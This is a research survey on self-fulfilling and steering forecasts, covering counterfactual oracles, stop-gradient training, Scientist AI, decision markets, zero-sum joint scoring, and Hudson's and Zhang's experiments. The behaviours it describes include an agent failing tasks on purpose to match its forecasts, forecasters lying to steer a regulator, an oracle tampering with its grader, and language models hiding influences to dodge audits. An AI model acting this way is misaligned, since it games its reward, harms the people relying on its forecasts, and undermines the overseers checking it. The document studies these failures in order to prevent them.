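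An agent that forecasts its own success has more influence, because it can change each result directly. Suppose developers calibrated an agent when it could do 30 percent of a group of tasks, and further training then raised this to 60 percent. Its old records are out of date, but any new ones will come from its own attempts. If it forecasts failure and fails on purpose, the new records will match its forecasts, and recalibrating on them will not stop the sabotage.

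### Telling honest error from steering

An honest predictor can become inaccurate because the questions have changed, as happened in LM2LM. An agent that fails on purpose, however, can forecast its failures perfectly. A check based only on forecast errors would therefore flag the honest predictor and clear the agent that steers outcomes.

Developers could learn more by asking the agent for a forecast before a random half of its attempts and scoring it only on those attempts. The table shows three agents that can each succeed 60 percent of the time.

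| Agent | Forecast | Success rate when asked for a forecast | Success rate when not asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and accurate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Honest but overconfident | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Fails on purpose to improve its score | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Fresh results would correct the overconfident agent without any change in how it works. They would not reveal a problem with the agent that fails on purpose, because its forecasts are already accurate, but the difference between its two success rates would.

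A difference doesn't always mean sabotage, because an agent that expects to fail may stop early to save money, as a sensible contractor would in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. Developers would need to tell the agent to finish every attempt during the test. They would also need to compare it with a version from before it was trained with the forecasting reward, because an agent that has learned to give up on difficult tasks might do so whether or not anyone asks for a forecast.

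## Training methods that keep the forecast's effects out of its score

Developers who want to train a forecaster on bank runs or elections need to avoid rewarding it for influencing the results. They could hide some forecasts until the outcome is known and train only on those. They could train on the outcomes of published forecasts but treat each outcome as if the forecast had not affected it. Or they could train on a fixed archive and have separate software decide what to publish.

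### Sealed forecasts

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle answers a question with a forecast, and a random draw decides whether anyone will read it. Suppose the draw seals one forecast in 20. An automated system stores the sealed forecast, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. For the other 19, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its episode ends before people read the forecast, so nothing they do afterwards can change its reward.

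In the bank example, the chance of a run is 0.2 if nobody sees a forecast. The expected quadratic reward for reporting p is therefore

0.05 × [−0.16 − (p − 0.2)²],

which is highest at p = 0.2. A report of 1 might cause a run, but only if people read it, and then the oracle gains nothing from being right. The oracle must have no influence over the draw, though. Under this rule a published forecast earns 0 and an honest sealed one loses 0.16 on average, so an oracle that could prevent sealing would gain by doing so.

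*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the method as ordinary supervised learning on a random sample of live questions. If the sample is drawn after the forecasts are made, the forecaster can't behave differently on the questions that will be scored. Sealed forecasts of bank runs, which a published forecast could affect, can therefore distinguish types of predictor that forecasts of rain can't.

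The trained predictor estimates what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on their made-up companies. Its error fell to zero on sealed forecasts but not on published ones, because publication changes the companies' profits.

Sometimes the reader needs a sealed estimate, one that predicts what will happen if nobody reads it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want a self-defeating prophecy. A 30 percent forecast of a measles outbreak is a useful warning even if publishing it lowers the risk to 10 percent. The paper also proposes a variant in which the forecaster calculates its answer in a model of the world where nobody reads it. Developers then don't need to hide any real forecasts, but they also have no sealed outcomes to check the model against.

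*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) adapts the method to a program that predicts the next item in a series. The program's input includes a marker whenever a forecast is sealed, and developers always ask it to predict as if the marker were there. Developers could also estimate how much publication changes the outcome by comparing its forecasts with and without the marker. But to forecast without the marker, the program would have to train on the outcomes of published forecasts, which sealing is meant to exclude.

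### The cost of sealing, and how it leaks

Hudson and Treutlein warn that sealed training can be slow and expensive. If developers seal one forecast in 20, they need 200,000 forecasts to get 10,000 training examples. If one bank in 1,000 has a run, those examples include only about ten runs. Developers also can't train on a forecast about next year until they know the outcome.

People also can't act on a forecast they haven't seen. In the measles example, sealing the forecasts for 1,000 towns would lead to about 200 more outbreaks than publishing them. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the question must still have an answer when the forecast is hidden. For example, an oracle can't be trained on whether a medical treatment will work unless someone tries the treatment in the sealed cases.

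Hudson and Treutlein expect sealed forecasts to reach people anyway, because those who get no answer will want to ask again, perhaps in different words. Suppose people ask about every bank twice, with a separate draw each time, and the forecaster answers p both times. When one answer is sealed, depositors still see the other 95 percent of the time. The recorded chance of a run is then 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × f(p), where f is the response function used earlier. Training settles where p equals that chance, at about 0.108, which is close to the fixed point at 0.1 and far from the 0.2 that the developers wanted to measure.

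Forecasts from a rival company leak in the same way, so two counterfactual predictors that read each other can end up forecasting 0.1 or 0.9. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that what matters is the outcome when both forecasts are hidden. If two companies each independently hid one forecast in 20, both would be hidden on only one question in 400. The companies would need 4 million shared questions to get 10,000 examples with both forecasts hidden, unless they agreed to use a single random draw to decide when to hide them.

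The score also depends on physical equipment, and the researcher Alex Turner objected in a comment on Dai's post that a capable oracle might look for ways to tamper with it. Another researcher, Paul Christiano, replied that gradient descent doesn't optimize for tampering, so the concern is what kind of model training produces. A model that tries to match the label and a model that tries to get a good reading from the grader behave identically as long as neither can tamper. Dai then realized that even a model that tries to match the label could improve its match by changing the label. Developers would need what Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent," one that minimizes its error while acting as if it had no influence on the label.

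Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can choose only from a short list of answers its developers consider safe. However, the effects of its answer still count toward its score, and even a yes-or-no answer could start a bank run.

### Treating the outcome as given

Developers can also train on published forecasts and use only part of the expected score's slope in each update. They keep the term for accuracy, G″(p)(f(p) − p), and leave out the term that rewards making the outcome easier to predict.

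A stop-gradient makes training software treat a quantity as a constant. If developers apply one to f(p), the second term disappears, and the remaining term is zero only where f(p) = p. Treutlein and Hudson analyzed this approach for oracles in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, and Oesterheld and colleagues included the analysis in their later paper.

Repeated retraining has a similar effect. Developers publish a forecast, record what happens, fit the model to the new records and publish again. Under a strictly proper score, the best fit to the outcomes that follow a forecast p is f(p), so each new forecast equals the probability that the previous one produced. The table shows what happens in the bank example if each round includes enough banks to measure that probability exactly.

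| Round of retraining | Starting at 0.59 | Starting at 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Both forecasters end up honest by the fixed-point standard, and training never rewarded either for steering. But a difference of 2 percentage points at the start determines whether one bank in ten fails or nine in ten do. Near 0.6 the slope of f is 1.225, so each round increases a forecast's distance from 0.6 by more than a fifth. Near 0.1 and 0.9 the slopes are 0.4 and 0.64, so each round brings a nearby forecast closer to that point.

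When the data are noisy, the starting forecast may not determine where the forecaster ends up. In a batch of 1,000 independent banks, the observed rate of runs typically differs from the true probability by about 1.5 percentage points. A forecaster that starts at 0.59 therefore has about a one-in-five chance of seeing a rate above 0.6 in its first batch, which would start it moving toward 0.9. A developer who understood this could choose the starting point to save the banks, but that is a decision about what happens to depositors and cannot be made on grounds of accuracy.

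Perdomo and colleagues distinguish full retraining after each round from taking a single gradient step, a difference that matters when people overreact to the forecast. In the measles example with the stronger response to warnings, full retraining ended up alternating between 0 and 60 percent. If the agency instead moved its forecast halfway toward each new outbreak rate, it would publish 30, 22.5, 24.4 and 23.9 percent, and soon settle at the correct 24 percent.

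Perdomo and colleagues prove that both procedures converge if the model's influence is limited enough and the loss function is suitable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends such results to squared and logarithmic losses that earlier proofs didn't cover. It also gives the first polynomial bounds on how many examples retraining needs.

Suppose that some part of an outcome, however small, doesn't depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of a product. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that suitably regularized retraining then converges to the direction of that stable part, even if the model's influence is far larger. For a forecaster that weighs several signs of trouble at a bank, the right direction would mean the right relative weights. It would not set the overall level of the forecasts, which determines how many banks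 fail in this example.

Developers lose all of this protection if they retrain several models and keep the one with the best live score, because that choice again rewards predictable outcomes.

### Training on an archive alone

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the nonprofit LawZero are developing Scientist AI, a system that separates forecasting from deciding what to publish. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates probabilities. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the Predictor to a network of theories that people can query.

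The Predictor learns from a fixed archive, which software first rewrites to show who said what. For example, the claim that the Earth is flat becomes a record that a website made the claim in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false, and the Predictor must separately estimate whether the claim is true. Direct measurements and the results of computations enter the archive as facts. Bengio and colleagues want to prevent the Predictor from picking up human goals by imitating text that people wrote to persuade others.

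The training target is a Bayesian posterior. The prior covers many causal theories and favors those with short descriptions. The target is the average of the theories' predictions, with each theory weighted by its prior probability and by how well it explains the archive. If two theories have equal weight and put the chance of a bank run at 10 and 30 percent, the target is 20 percent. The training loss must be zero when the Predictor matches this target on every question, and positive otherwise.

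Bengio and colleagues call the training consequence-invariant because it must not select the Predictor for the effects of its answers. They forbid any signal that rewards, penalizes or ranks a version of the Predictor for those effects, whether observed, predicted or desired. This rules out both reinforcement learning on the results of published forecasts and choosing between saved versions by their live accuracy.

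The outcomes of published forecasts can still enter a larger archive used in a later training run. If that archive recorded only which banks failed, successive Predictors could drift toward a fixed point, as retrained models do. To learn how depositors respond, the Predictor would also need records of varied published forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the archive.

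### Asking what would happen after each possible forecast

The Predictor must estimate, for example, the chance of a run if the system publishes 0.3. It treats the 0.3 as an outside intervention, which can change the future but is not evidence about the past. It does this for every possible forecast, and so estimates the whole response function. Training must not send any signal back to the Predictor through the published number.

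The method's success depends on how good those estimates are. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Scientist AI* that evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem.

Separate code, called the scaffold, searches for forecasts that the Predictor would still give after they were published, which here are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The code must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues allow it to choose the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of a specified harm. If that harm is a bank run, the code would publish 0.1.

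Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the least committal forecast. In the bank example, that would presumably be 0.6, the forecast closest to even odds. Publishing 0.6 would lead to 500 more runs per 1,000 banks than publishing 0.1, so such a rule can select the more harmful forecast.

If no forecast is consistent, the scaffold can publish the one closest to the probability that results from publishing it. For example, if a government intervenes against a Covid-19 wave only when the forecast is above 50 percent, the best choice is just above 50 percent. The government then intervenes, and a wave follows 25 percent of the time, so readers would need to know that the forecast is a compromise.

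A guardrail can also withhold a forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set limit compared with publishing nothing. A run has a probability of 0.2 if the system publishes nothing, so publishing 0.6 raises the log-odds by 1.79 and publishing 0.9 raises them by 3.58, while publishing 0.1 lowers them. With a limit of 1, the guardrail would block 0.6 and 0.9. This assumes that publishing nothing is the cautious option, but in the measles example it leads to the most outbreaks. Bengio and colleagues also leave designers to decide what counts as harm.

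### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even with an honest target, training might produce a dangerous predictor along the way. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. They prove that, at any step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

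R and C both depend on grouping possible predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the model's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

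Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1 in 100 chance and all were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

The calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In a neural network, though, a single learned rule can affect thousands of answers. If one flaw with a probability of 1 in 100 caused all the mistakes, 1 in 100 predictors would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions where large changes to the predictor barely affect its loss.

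They expect C to be small because outcome feedback is banned. Training then has no signal that points toward dangerous predictors, so it could favor them only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as accuracy.

They also give a formal version of the ban based on symmetry. In their example, a number moves one step right or left each turn, and the predictor forecasts the chance of a step right. Any published forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is correct, because the actual chance is set equal to it. To steer the number toward +10, a predictor would forecast 3/4 when the number is below 10 and 1/4 when it is above. But nothing in the setup distinguishes left from right, so an invariant predictor must give mirror-image forecasts at mirror-image positions. If it favors a step right at 5, it must favor a step left at −5, which moves the number away from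 +10.

The predictor could still steer the number toward zero, because changing the sign of zero leaves it unchanged. The protection depends on how many such symmetries a question has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyze. It isn't obvious, for example, that a bank's failure and its survival are symmetric in this way.

### What the paper argues without proving

The proof of the bound takes only a few lines. Most of the difficulty is in its premises and in the other conditions a safe system would need.

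| Condition | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued from the number of coordinated errors they need, and proved only under further assumptions |
| Training doesn't make them much more common | Argued from the absence of a signal that favors them |
| The Predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed, given enough computation |
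| Statements keep their intended meaning in unfamiliar subjects | Assumed, with suggestions for testing it |
| The posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail over a long series of answers | Assumed, and to be checked for each use |

The last condition is needed because many forecasts could each pass the guardrail and still do serious harm together. The bound also relies on the posterior's estimates of danger, so it can't account for a hazard that the archive gives no reason to expect.

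Bengio and colleagues state that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small. The exact relationship between the ban on outcome feedback and the formal symmetry condition also remains open. The paper specifies what the archive-rewriting software must do but gives no complete algorithm for it, and it reports no experiments with a trained Predictor.

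If the argument about C fails, Bengio and colleagues rely on a simpler result. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior is safe. This result does not cover how dangerous the Predictor might be before it is close to the posterior.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that training might produce a hidden optimizer, a system inside the Predictor with its own goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a system could do serious harm only by making coordinated errors on safety questions. Training penalizes those errors, which requires the loss to give enough weight to questions about the effects of published answers. An archive of rain contains no such questions, and even an archive that includes them may lack recorded answers to many, so training would have to detect errors through inconsistencies with the Predictor's other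 beliefs. A hidden optimizer would also be a single cause of many errors, so calculations that treat the errors as independent are least reliable here.

The Predictor might also have knowledge that it can't or doesn't put into words. Getting a model to report such knowledge is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In Scientist AI, the Explainer proposes relevant statements in ordinary language, the Predictor assigns them probabilities, and the system can combine these into its answer. A misleading explanation would then have to fit a set of related probabilities. This is a stronger check than reading a language model's reasoning, which in Sarfati and colleagues' experiments sometimes left out an article that had changed the forecast. But the Predictor can also answer without an explanation, and Bengio and colleagues concede that beliefs that can't be put into words could escape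 the check.

According to *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*'s summary of a talk by Bengio, such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. That is less reassuring for a guardrail, because failing to report a known danger could do as much harm as lying about it.

The safety argument does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. A Predictor with no incentive to influence the outcome could still underestimate how strongly depositors would react to its forecast, and so cause a bank run. Bengio and colleagues recommend wide safety margins and say the Predictor should give no answer when uncertainty is high. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, treat the Predictor as one layer of protection among several. If an AI agent proposed a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the chance that the patch would interrupt an essential service, and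 independent checks and monitoring would supplement that estimate.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an independent response to an earlier version of the proposal, questions whether the design could work at all. It argues that a system can't learn the correct causal model from data unless it also acts or makes causal assumptions. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The later paper does make causal assumptions, including that the future follows the same mechanisms as the past. Those may be enough for physics, but it is harder to infer from an archive how depositors would react to a forecaster they have never encountered, and the suggested artificial situations might not resemble a real panic.

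The same critic warns that an honest answer can be dangerous. The system might answer a question about how to cure cancer with a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail could block that answer only if the Predictor detected the danger and the designers had counted it as harm.

Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, reports that other critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory and fear it will arrive too late to matter. Companies already have capable language models, but Bengio and colleagues don't plan to build the Predictor from one. They suggest fine-tuning an existing model with their method as an experiment, which could provide earlier evidence about its safety and accuracy.

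## Conditional forecasts, competing forecasters and the experiments on influence

The system designed by Bengio and colleagues estimates what would happen after each possible forecast. Estimating what would happen after each possible decision is often simpler. Climate scientists do this when they project temperatures under several air pollution scenarios, an example Boeken and colleagues use.

Suppose a regulator can try to save a failing bank by either arranging a merger or lending it money, and asks a forecaster how likely the bank is to survive in each case. If only the regulator sees the two forecasts, the correct answers are the same whatever the forecaster reports. But the forecaster can still influence which option the regulator chooses, which gives it a new reason to lie.

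### Lying about the better option

Othman and Sandholm illustrated the problem in 2010 with two actions whose chances of success are 0.5 and 0.25. Suppose these are the bank's chances of surviving after a merger and after a loan. The regulator chooses the option with the higher forecast. Developers can then score only the forecast for that option, because nobody learns what would have happened under the other.

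| Forecast for the merger | Forecast for the loan | Regulator's choice | Expected logarithmic score | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 0.25 (true) | Merger | −0.693 | −0.250 |
| 0.2 (false) | 0.25 (true) | Loan | −0.562 | −0.188 |

The lie improves the score because the outcome of a loan that fails three times in four is more predictable than that of a merger that works half the time. It also leads to 250 more failures per 1,000 such banks. A calibration check would not detect the lie, because a quarter of the banks that receive loans survive, as forecast.

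If the merger would save the bank 95 percent of the time, the better option would also be the more predictable one, and the forecaster would have no reason to lie. But Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric score, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can guarantee honesty from a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. If the score is also strictly proper, symmetry gives the convex curve G the same height at 0.25 and 0.75, so G must be lower at 0.5. Under any such score, the forecaster in the original example therefore expects to do better if the regulator chooses the loan.

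*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) uses the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. As in the Covid-19 example, the threshold means that no forecast is correct. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70 percent, so these patients do not get the extra care.

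Asking for both risks makes a correct answer possible, but doesn't guarantee that it gets the best score. If the forecaster correctly reports a risk of 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it, the hospital provides the care and the expected quadratic score is −0.16. If the forecaster instead claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90 percent, the hospital withholds it, the expected score improves to −0.09, and 90 of every 100 such patients die instead of 20.

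In both examples, the forecaster lies only about the option that nobody takes. Boeken and colleagues show that it may also gain by misreporting the chosen option, if the decision-maker tends to choose a hard-to-predict option when the forecasts are accurate and an easy-to-predict one when they are not. They prove that, as a result, no ordinary score, such as Brier's, rewards correct conditional forecasts under every way of making decisions.

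### Random decisions and payment for results

A regulator who believes the forecaster's lie about the merger never tries one, so the lie is never tested. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, prevent this by having the decision-maker choose at random, with every option having some chance of being chosen. They divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the option chosen.

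Suppose the regulator takes the option with the higher forecast 95 percent of the time and the other 5 percent. An honest forecaster's expected quadratic score is

0.95 × (−0.25/0.95) + 0.05 × (−0.1875/0.05) = −0.4375.

The probability of each choice cancels out of the expected score, so the forecaster can't gain by changing it. Reporting 0.2 for the merger makes the regulator choose it only 5 percent of the time, but each error then counts 20 times as much. The expected score falls to −0.5275, so the forecaster does better by reporting honestly.

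Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty is possible only if every option has some chance of being taken. In the example, the regulator would have to give loans to 50 of every 1,000 banks, and 12 or 13 more banks would fail as a result. A smaller chance would save more of these banks but magnify the scores further, without limit as the chance approaches zero. It would also slow training. If the regulator took an option once in 10,000 decisions, developers would need 10 million decisions to collect 1,000 examples of it.

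The decision-maker also has to keep the promise to choose at random. Chen and colleagues doubt that a manager would hire the slower of two software developers just to keep a forecaster honest. A regulator would find it even harder to choose an option that would probably cause a financial crisis.

Developers could instead reward the forecaster for good results, as Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed. Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus for accuracy, which gives the forecaster a reason to report the right number too. Suppose it gets one point if the bank survives, plus 0.2 times one minus the squared error of its forecast. It then averages 0.65 points if it is honest and about 0.41 if it lies about the merger. Lying scores lower because the merger raises the chance of survival by 0.25, which is worth 0.25 points on average, and the accuracy bonus can never exceed 0.2.

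The developers need to know in advance which outcomes are good and roughly how far apart the options are. Hudson objects that people often can't specify their preferences this completely. If they instead decide afterward how good the result was, the forecaster may gain by influencing their judgment.

### Two forecasters with opposite scores

Hudson proposed another solution in a paper first released in December 2024. Two forecasters predict the result of each option, and each receives its own proper score minus the other's. With more than two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores. The scores always add up to zero, so the competition is zero-sum.

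Choosing a more predictable option no longer helps a forecaster. If both forecasters report honestly, each scores zero either way: −0.25 minus −0.25 after a merger, or −0.1875 minus −0.1875 after a loan. Making the result less predictable doesn't help either, because it hurts both equally.

The regulator also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In the main version of Hudson's method, it believes the more favorable forecast for each option. The table uses the quadratic score and assumes that both forecasters correctly give the loan a 0.25 chance of success.

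| First forecast for the merger | Second forecast for the merger | Regulator's choice | First forecaster's expected score | Second forecaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Merger | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Merger | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Loan | 0 | 0 |

If both forecasters understate the merger's chance of saving the bank, either can gain 0.09 by switching to the truth. Exaggerating the loan's chance fails too. If both put it at 60 percent, one can switch to the true 25 percent. The regulator still believes the higher forecast and makes the loan, and the honest forecaster gains about 0.12.

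Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, the regulator takes the best option in every equilibrium, meaning every combination of reports in which no forecaster could gain by changing its own report. This also holds if the regulator averages two forecasts, given a standard assumption about the regulator's preferences. With three or more forecasters, averaging can fail because one honest forecaster may not outweigh the rest.

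The method does less to keep forecasts honest for options the regulator doesn't take. A forecaster gains nothing by lying about them, but usually loses nothing either. A very large error is risky, because a rival can make that option look attractive and profit from the error if the regulator takes it. If the regulator wants honest forecasts for several options, it only needs to choose at random among the acceptable ones, whereas Chen and colleagues' method requires some chance of taking even the catastrophic ones.

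Each option also has to be described in enough detail. If someone choosing a restaurant asks how much they would enjoy each one without specifying a dish, the forecast could still affect what they order. Adding these details greatly increases the number of options, but Hudson shows that a decision-maker can find the best one by repeatedly comparing two halves of the list. With 1,024 options, this takes ten comparisons.

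### What the forecasters need to have in common

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the forecasters know the same things. Chen and colleagues' example of two software developers shows why. A prediction market gives developer A a 60 percent chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80 percent chance. An expert believes A's chance is really 70 percent and B's forecast is right. The market pays for improvements on the previous forecast, but only for the developer the manager hires. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because B's forecast needed no correction. If the expert instead corrects A's forecast to 70 percent and pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and the expert profits from the correction.

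When two forecasters compete and one knows more than the other, the better-informed one has the same incentive to misreport. Suppose an uninformed forecaster gives every option a 50 percent chance, and the regulator averages the two forecasts. If the informed forecaster is honest, the regulator chooses the merger and both forecasters score zero. If it reports 0.2 for the merger, the averages are 0.35 for the merger and 0.375 for the loan, so the regulator makes the loan. The informed forecaster then gains 0.0625 because it knows more about loans than its rival does.

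Developers could use two copies of one model, which would have the same knowledge. Hudson's post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* points out that each copy would then have to treat only its own report as under its control. An acausal predictor, which expects its copy to give the same report, would expect a score of zero whatever it reported, so it would have no incentive to steer the outcome or to be accurate.

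The competition also doesn't remove incentives to influence outcomes by other means. A commenter on Hudson's post imagines that every forecaster expects Bob to win a presidential election. One of them could bribe Bob to drop out and then forecast that Alice will win. Hudson agrees that forecasters who can act this way could gain by making their own predictions come true, and sees an advantage in models that can only make predictions.

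Hudson proves that, among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can provide this guarantee, and concludes that training is unlikely to create the right incentives by accident. Using a zero-sum score for rain forecasts wouldn't help. A forecaster can't change a rival's score on tomorrow's rain, so subtracting that score leaves the best report the same. Developers would have to use the zero-sum score on questions where forecasts affect decisions.

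### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested these ideas in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Eight other variables described the circumstances, and a randomly generated neural network determined the true probability of each outcome after each action. The models had to learn these probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with randomly generated preferences usually chose actions that looked good according to the forecasts, but sometimes chose others.

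Let d_a be the probability that the decision-maker takes action a, and s_a the expected score of the forecast for it. A model's expected score is Σ d_a s_a. If the model changes its forecasts slightly, this changes by

Σ d_a Δs_a + Σ s_a Δd_a.

The first sum is the gain from making the forecasts more accurate, and the second is the gain from changing the decision. Ordinary training leaves out the second sum. Hudson deliberately included it by passing the gradient (the signal that adjusts the model) through the decision, which directly rewarded the models for steering it.

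The first experiment compared ordinary training on this signal with two versions of the zero-sum method. The exact version set each model against a copy that made identical forecasts. The other version used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts from the same model and set them against each other. Hudson used dropout in every condition so that it couldn't explain the differences between them.

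| Training | Accuracy for the actions taken | Accuracy across all eight actions | Value to the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Rose the most | Rose, then fell sharply | Leveled off early |
| Either zero-sum version | Rose | Rose | Kept rising and ended higher |

Without intervention, the models learned to steer the decision-maker toward predictable actions. Developers who checked only the forecasts for the actions that were taken would have preferred these models, even though the models gave worse advice. The differences between the zero-sum versions and ordinary training were statistically significant.

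Steering also reinforced itself. A model that forecast an action's results poorly could improve its score by making the action look unattractive, so that the decision-maker chose it less often. Correcting the forecast could then lower the score by leading the decision-maker to choose the action more often, so the scoring gave the model an incentive to leave its worst forecasts uncorrected.

The second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer and compared three ways of training them to stop. Two were the zero-sum versions, and the third removed the gradient through the decision, which Hudson likens to training the model only on historical data. All three reduced steering. The dropout version worked faster than the third method and led to more accurate forecasts and better decisions.

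The exact zero-sum version performed much like the historical treatment, as expected from the formula. In a zero-sum competition, s_a in the second sum becomes the difference between the two forecasters' scores. If their forecasts are identical, this difference is zero and only the accuracy term remains.

The evidence that the dropout version is better is fairly weak. Its advantage over the historical treatment was statistically significant, but its advantage over the exact version, which gives nearly the same training signal, was not. Hudson's explanation also changed. The first version of the paper, Hudson (2024), *Joint Scoring Rules*, suggests that dropout led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions. The 2025 version suggests that whichever forecaster was more accurate about a neglected action gained from having the decision-maker take it.

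### Prevention and cure

Hudson also trained the models on historical data before the main experiment, and the results didn't change much. Early training on outcomes the models couldn't influence therefore gave them little lasting protection against later training that rewarded steering. A developer who trains a forecaster on rain and then rewards it for the accuracy of its published forecasts about banks shouldn't rely on the earlier training to keep it honest.

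But the check doesn't show what happens without the later rewards. A model trained only on historical data and then deployed without further training might not steer at all. Hudson lists four ways that steering could arise: generalization from historical data, a model that searches for high-scoring reports, selection between models, and training methods that don't use gradients. The experiments instead put the incentive directly into the training signal.

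Hudson's historical treatment corrected steering slowly and incompletely, probably because a steering model affects which of its forecasts get corrected. If the model has made a merger look so bad that the regulator arranges one only 1 percent of the time, only 1 percent of the training signal concerns mergers. Rain data would work even less well because they would contain no mergers, whereas the historical treatment at least used outcomes of the same decisions that the model had learned to influence.

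The simulation is also much simpler than a language model giving advice. Its models weren't pretrained on text, so unlike a language model they couldn't have learned beforehand that people react to forecasts. Hudson acknowledges that the method needs testing in more complex settings, especially with real data.

In the discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson doubts that training only on data the forecasts can't affect could instill incentives that carry over to situations where they can. This is partly why the paper tests whether steering can be removed afterwards. Hudson also suggests including forecasts that influence simple AI decision-makers in a model's early training, with a score that doesn't reward steering. The model might learn to avoid steering in those artificial cases but still steer elsewhere, although Hudson thinks this would be a somewhat unnatural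 way for it to generalize.

### Language models and incentives to misreport

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, tested whether language models misreport when their report affects which of their statements someone checks. They asked models to answer a question and then rate how much each fact in it had influenced the answer. For example, a model might rate how much a job candidate's lateness had affected its recommendation. The researchers could check a rating by changing that fact and seeing whether the answer changed, but they assumed they could make only a limited number of checks.

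If the researchers mostly check the facts that the model rates as important, the model has a reason to rate every fact as unimportant. Suppose that changing a fact alters the answer half the time, and the researchers test it with three changes. Even a truthful rating then has an expected squared error of 0.083, because the observed rate will differ from one half by chance. Rating every fact at zero avoids the checks and therefore the penalty. The model can't change how much a fact influenced the answer it has already given, but it can affect which ratings get scored, much as the forecaster did by talking the regulator out of a merger.

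The researchers offered five language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families a choice of reports. When they listed the expected payoff of each report, the models overwhelmingly chose to hide the influences if checks depended on the ratings, and to tell the truth otherwise. When the researchers described only the rule for choosing checks, the models adapted to it much less. In repeated rounds with feedback, checks that depended on the ratings led the models to hide the influences more often.

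As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose making some of the checks independent of the report. In calculations for an idealized score-maximizer, reserving 10 percent of the budget for such checks raised truthful reporting from 63 percent, when all the checks depended on the report, to about 98 percent. This approach resembles Chen and colleagues' randomized decisions but costs less, because checking an unimportant fact is far cheaper than giving a bank the wrong kind of help.

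Just telling a model that it will be graded may have little effect. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested statements such as "you are graded on accuracy" in four tasks and found that they didn't change the models' behavior. Incentives can still matter when they are part of the task's rewards or decision rules. A forecaster might therefore show no response to its score in one test and exploit it in another where the reward is easier to see.

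### A direct test of transfer

Neither study trains language models only on outcomes they can't affect and then lets readers react to their forecasts. A direct test could train several copies of an open model on rainfall and other physical measurements, each with a different random seed. The researchers would choose which saved versions to keep based only on their accuracy on unseen weather, and then stop training.

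They would compare these models with the original model, because any tendency to steer might have come from its earlier training text. They would also need a group of models trained to steer simulated readers. If the test couldn't detect steering in that group, finding none in the weather-trained models would be little evidence that they don't steer.

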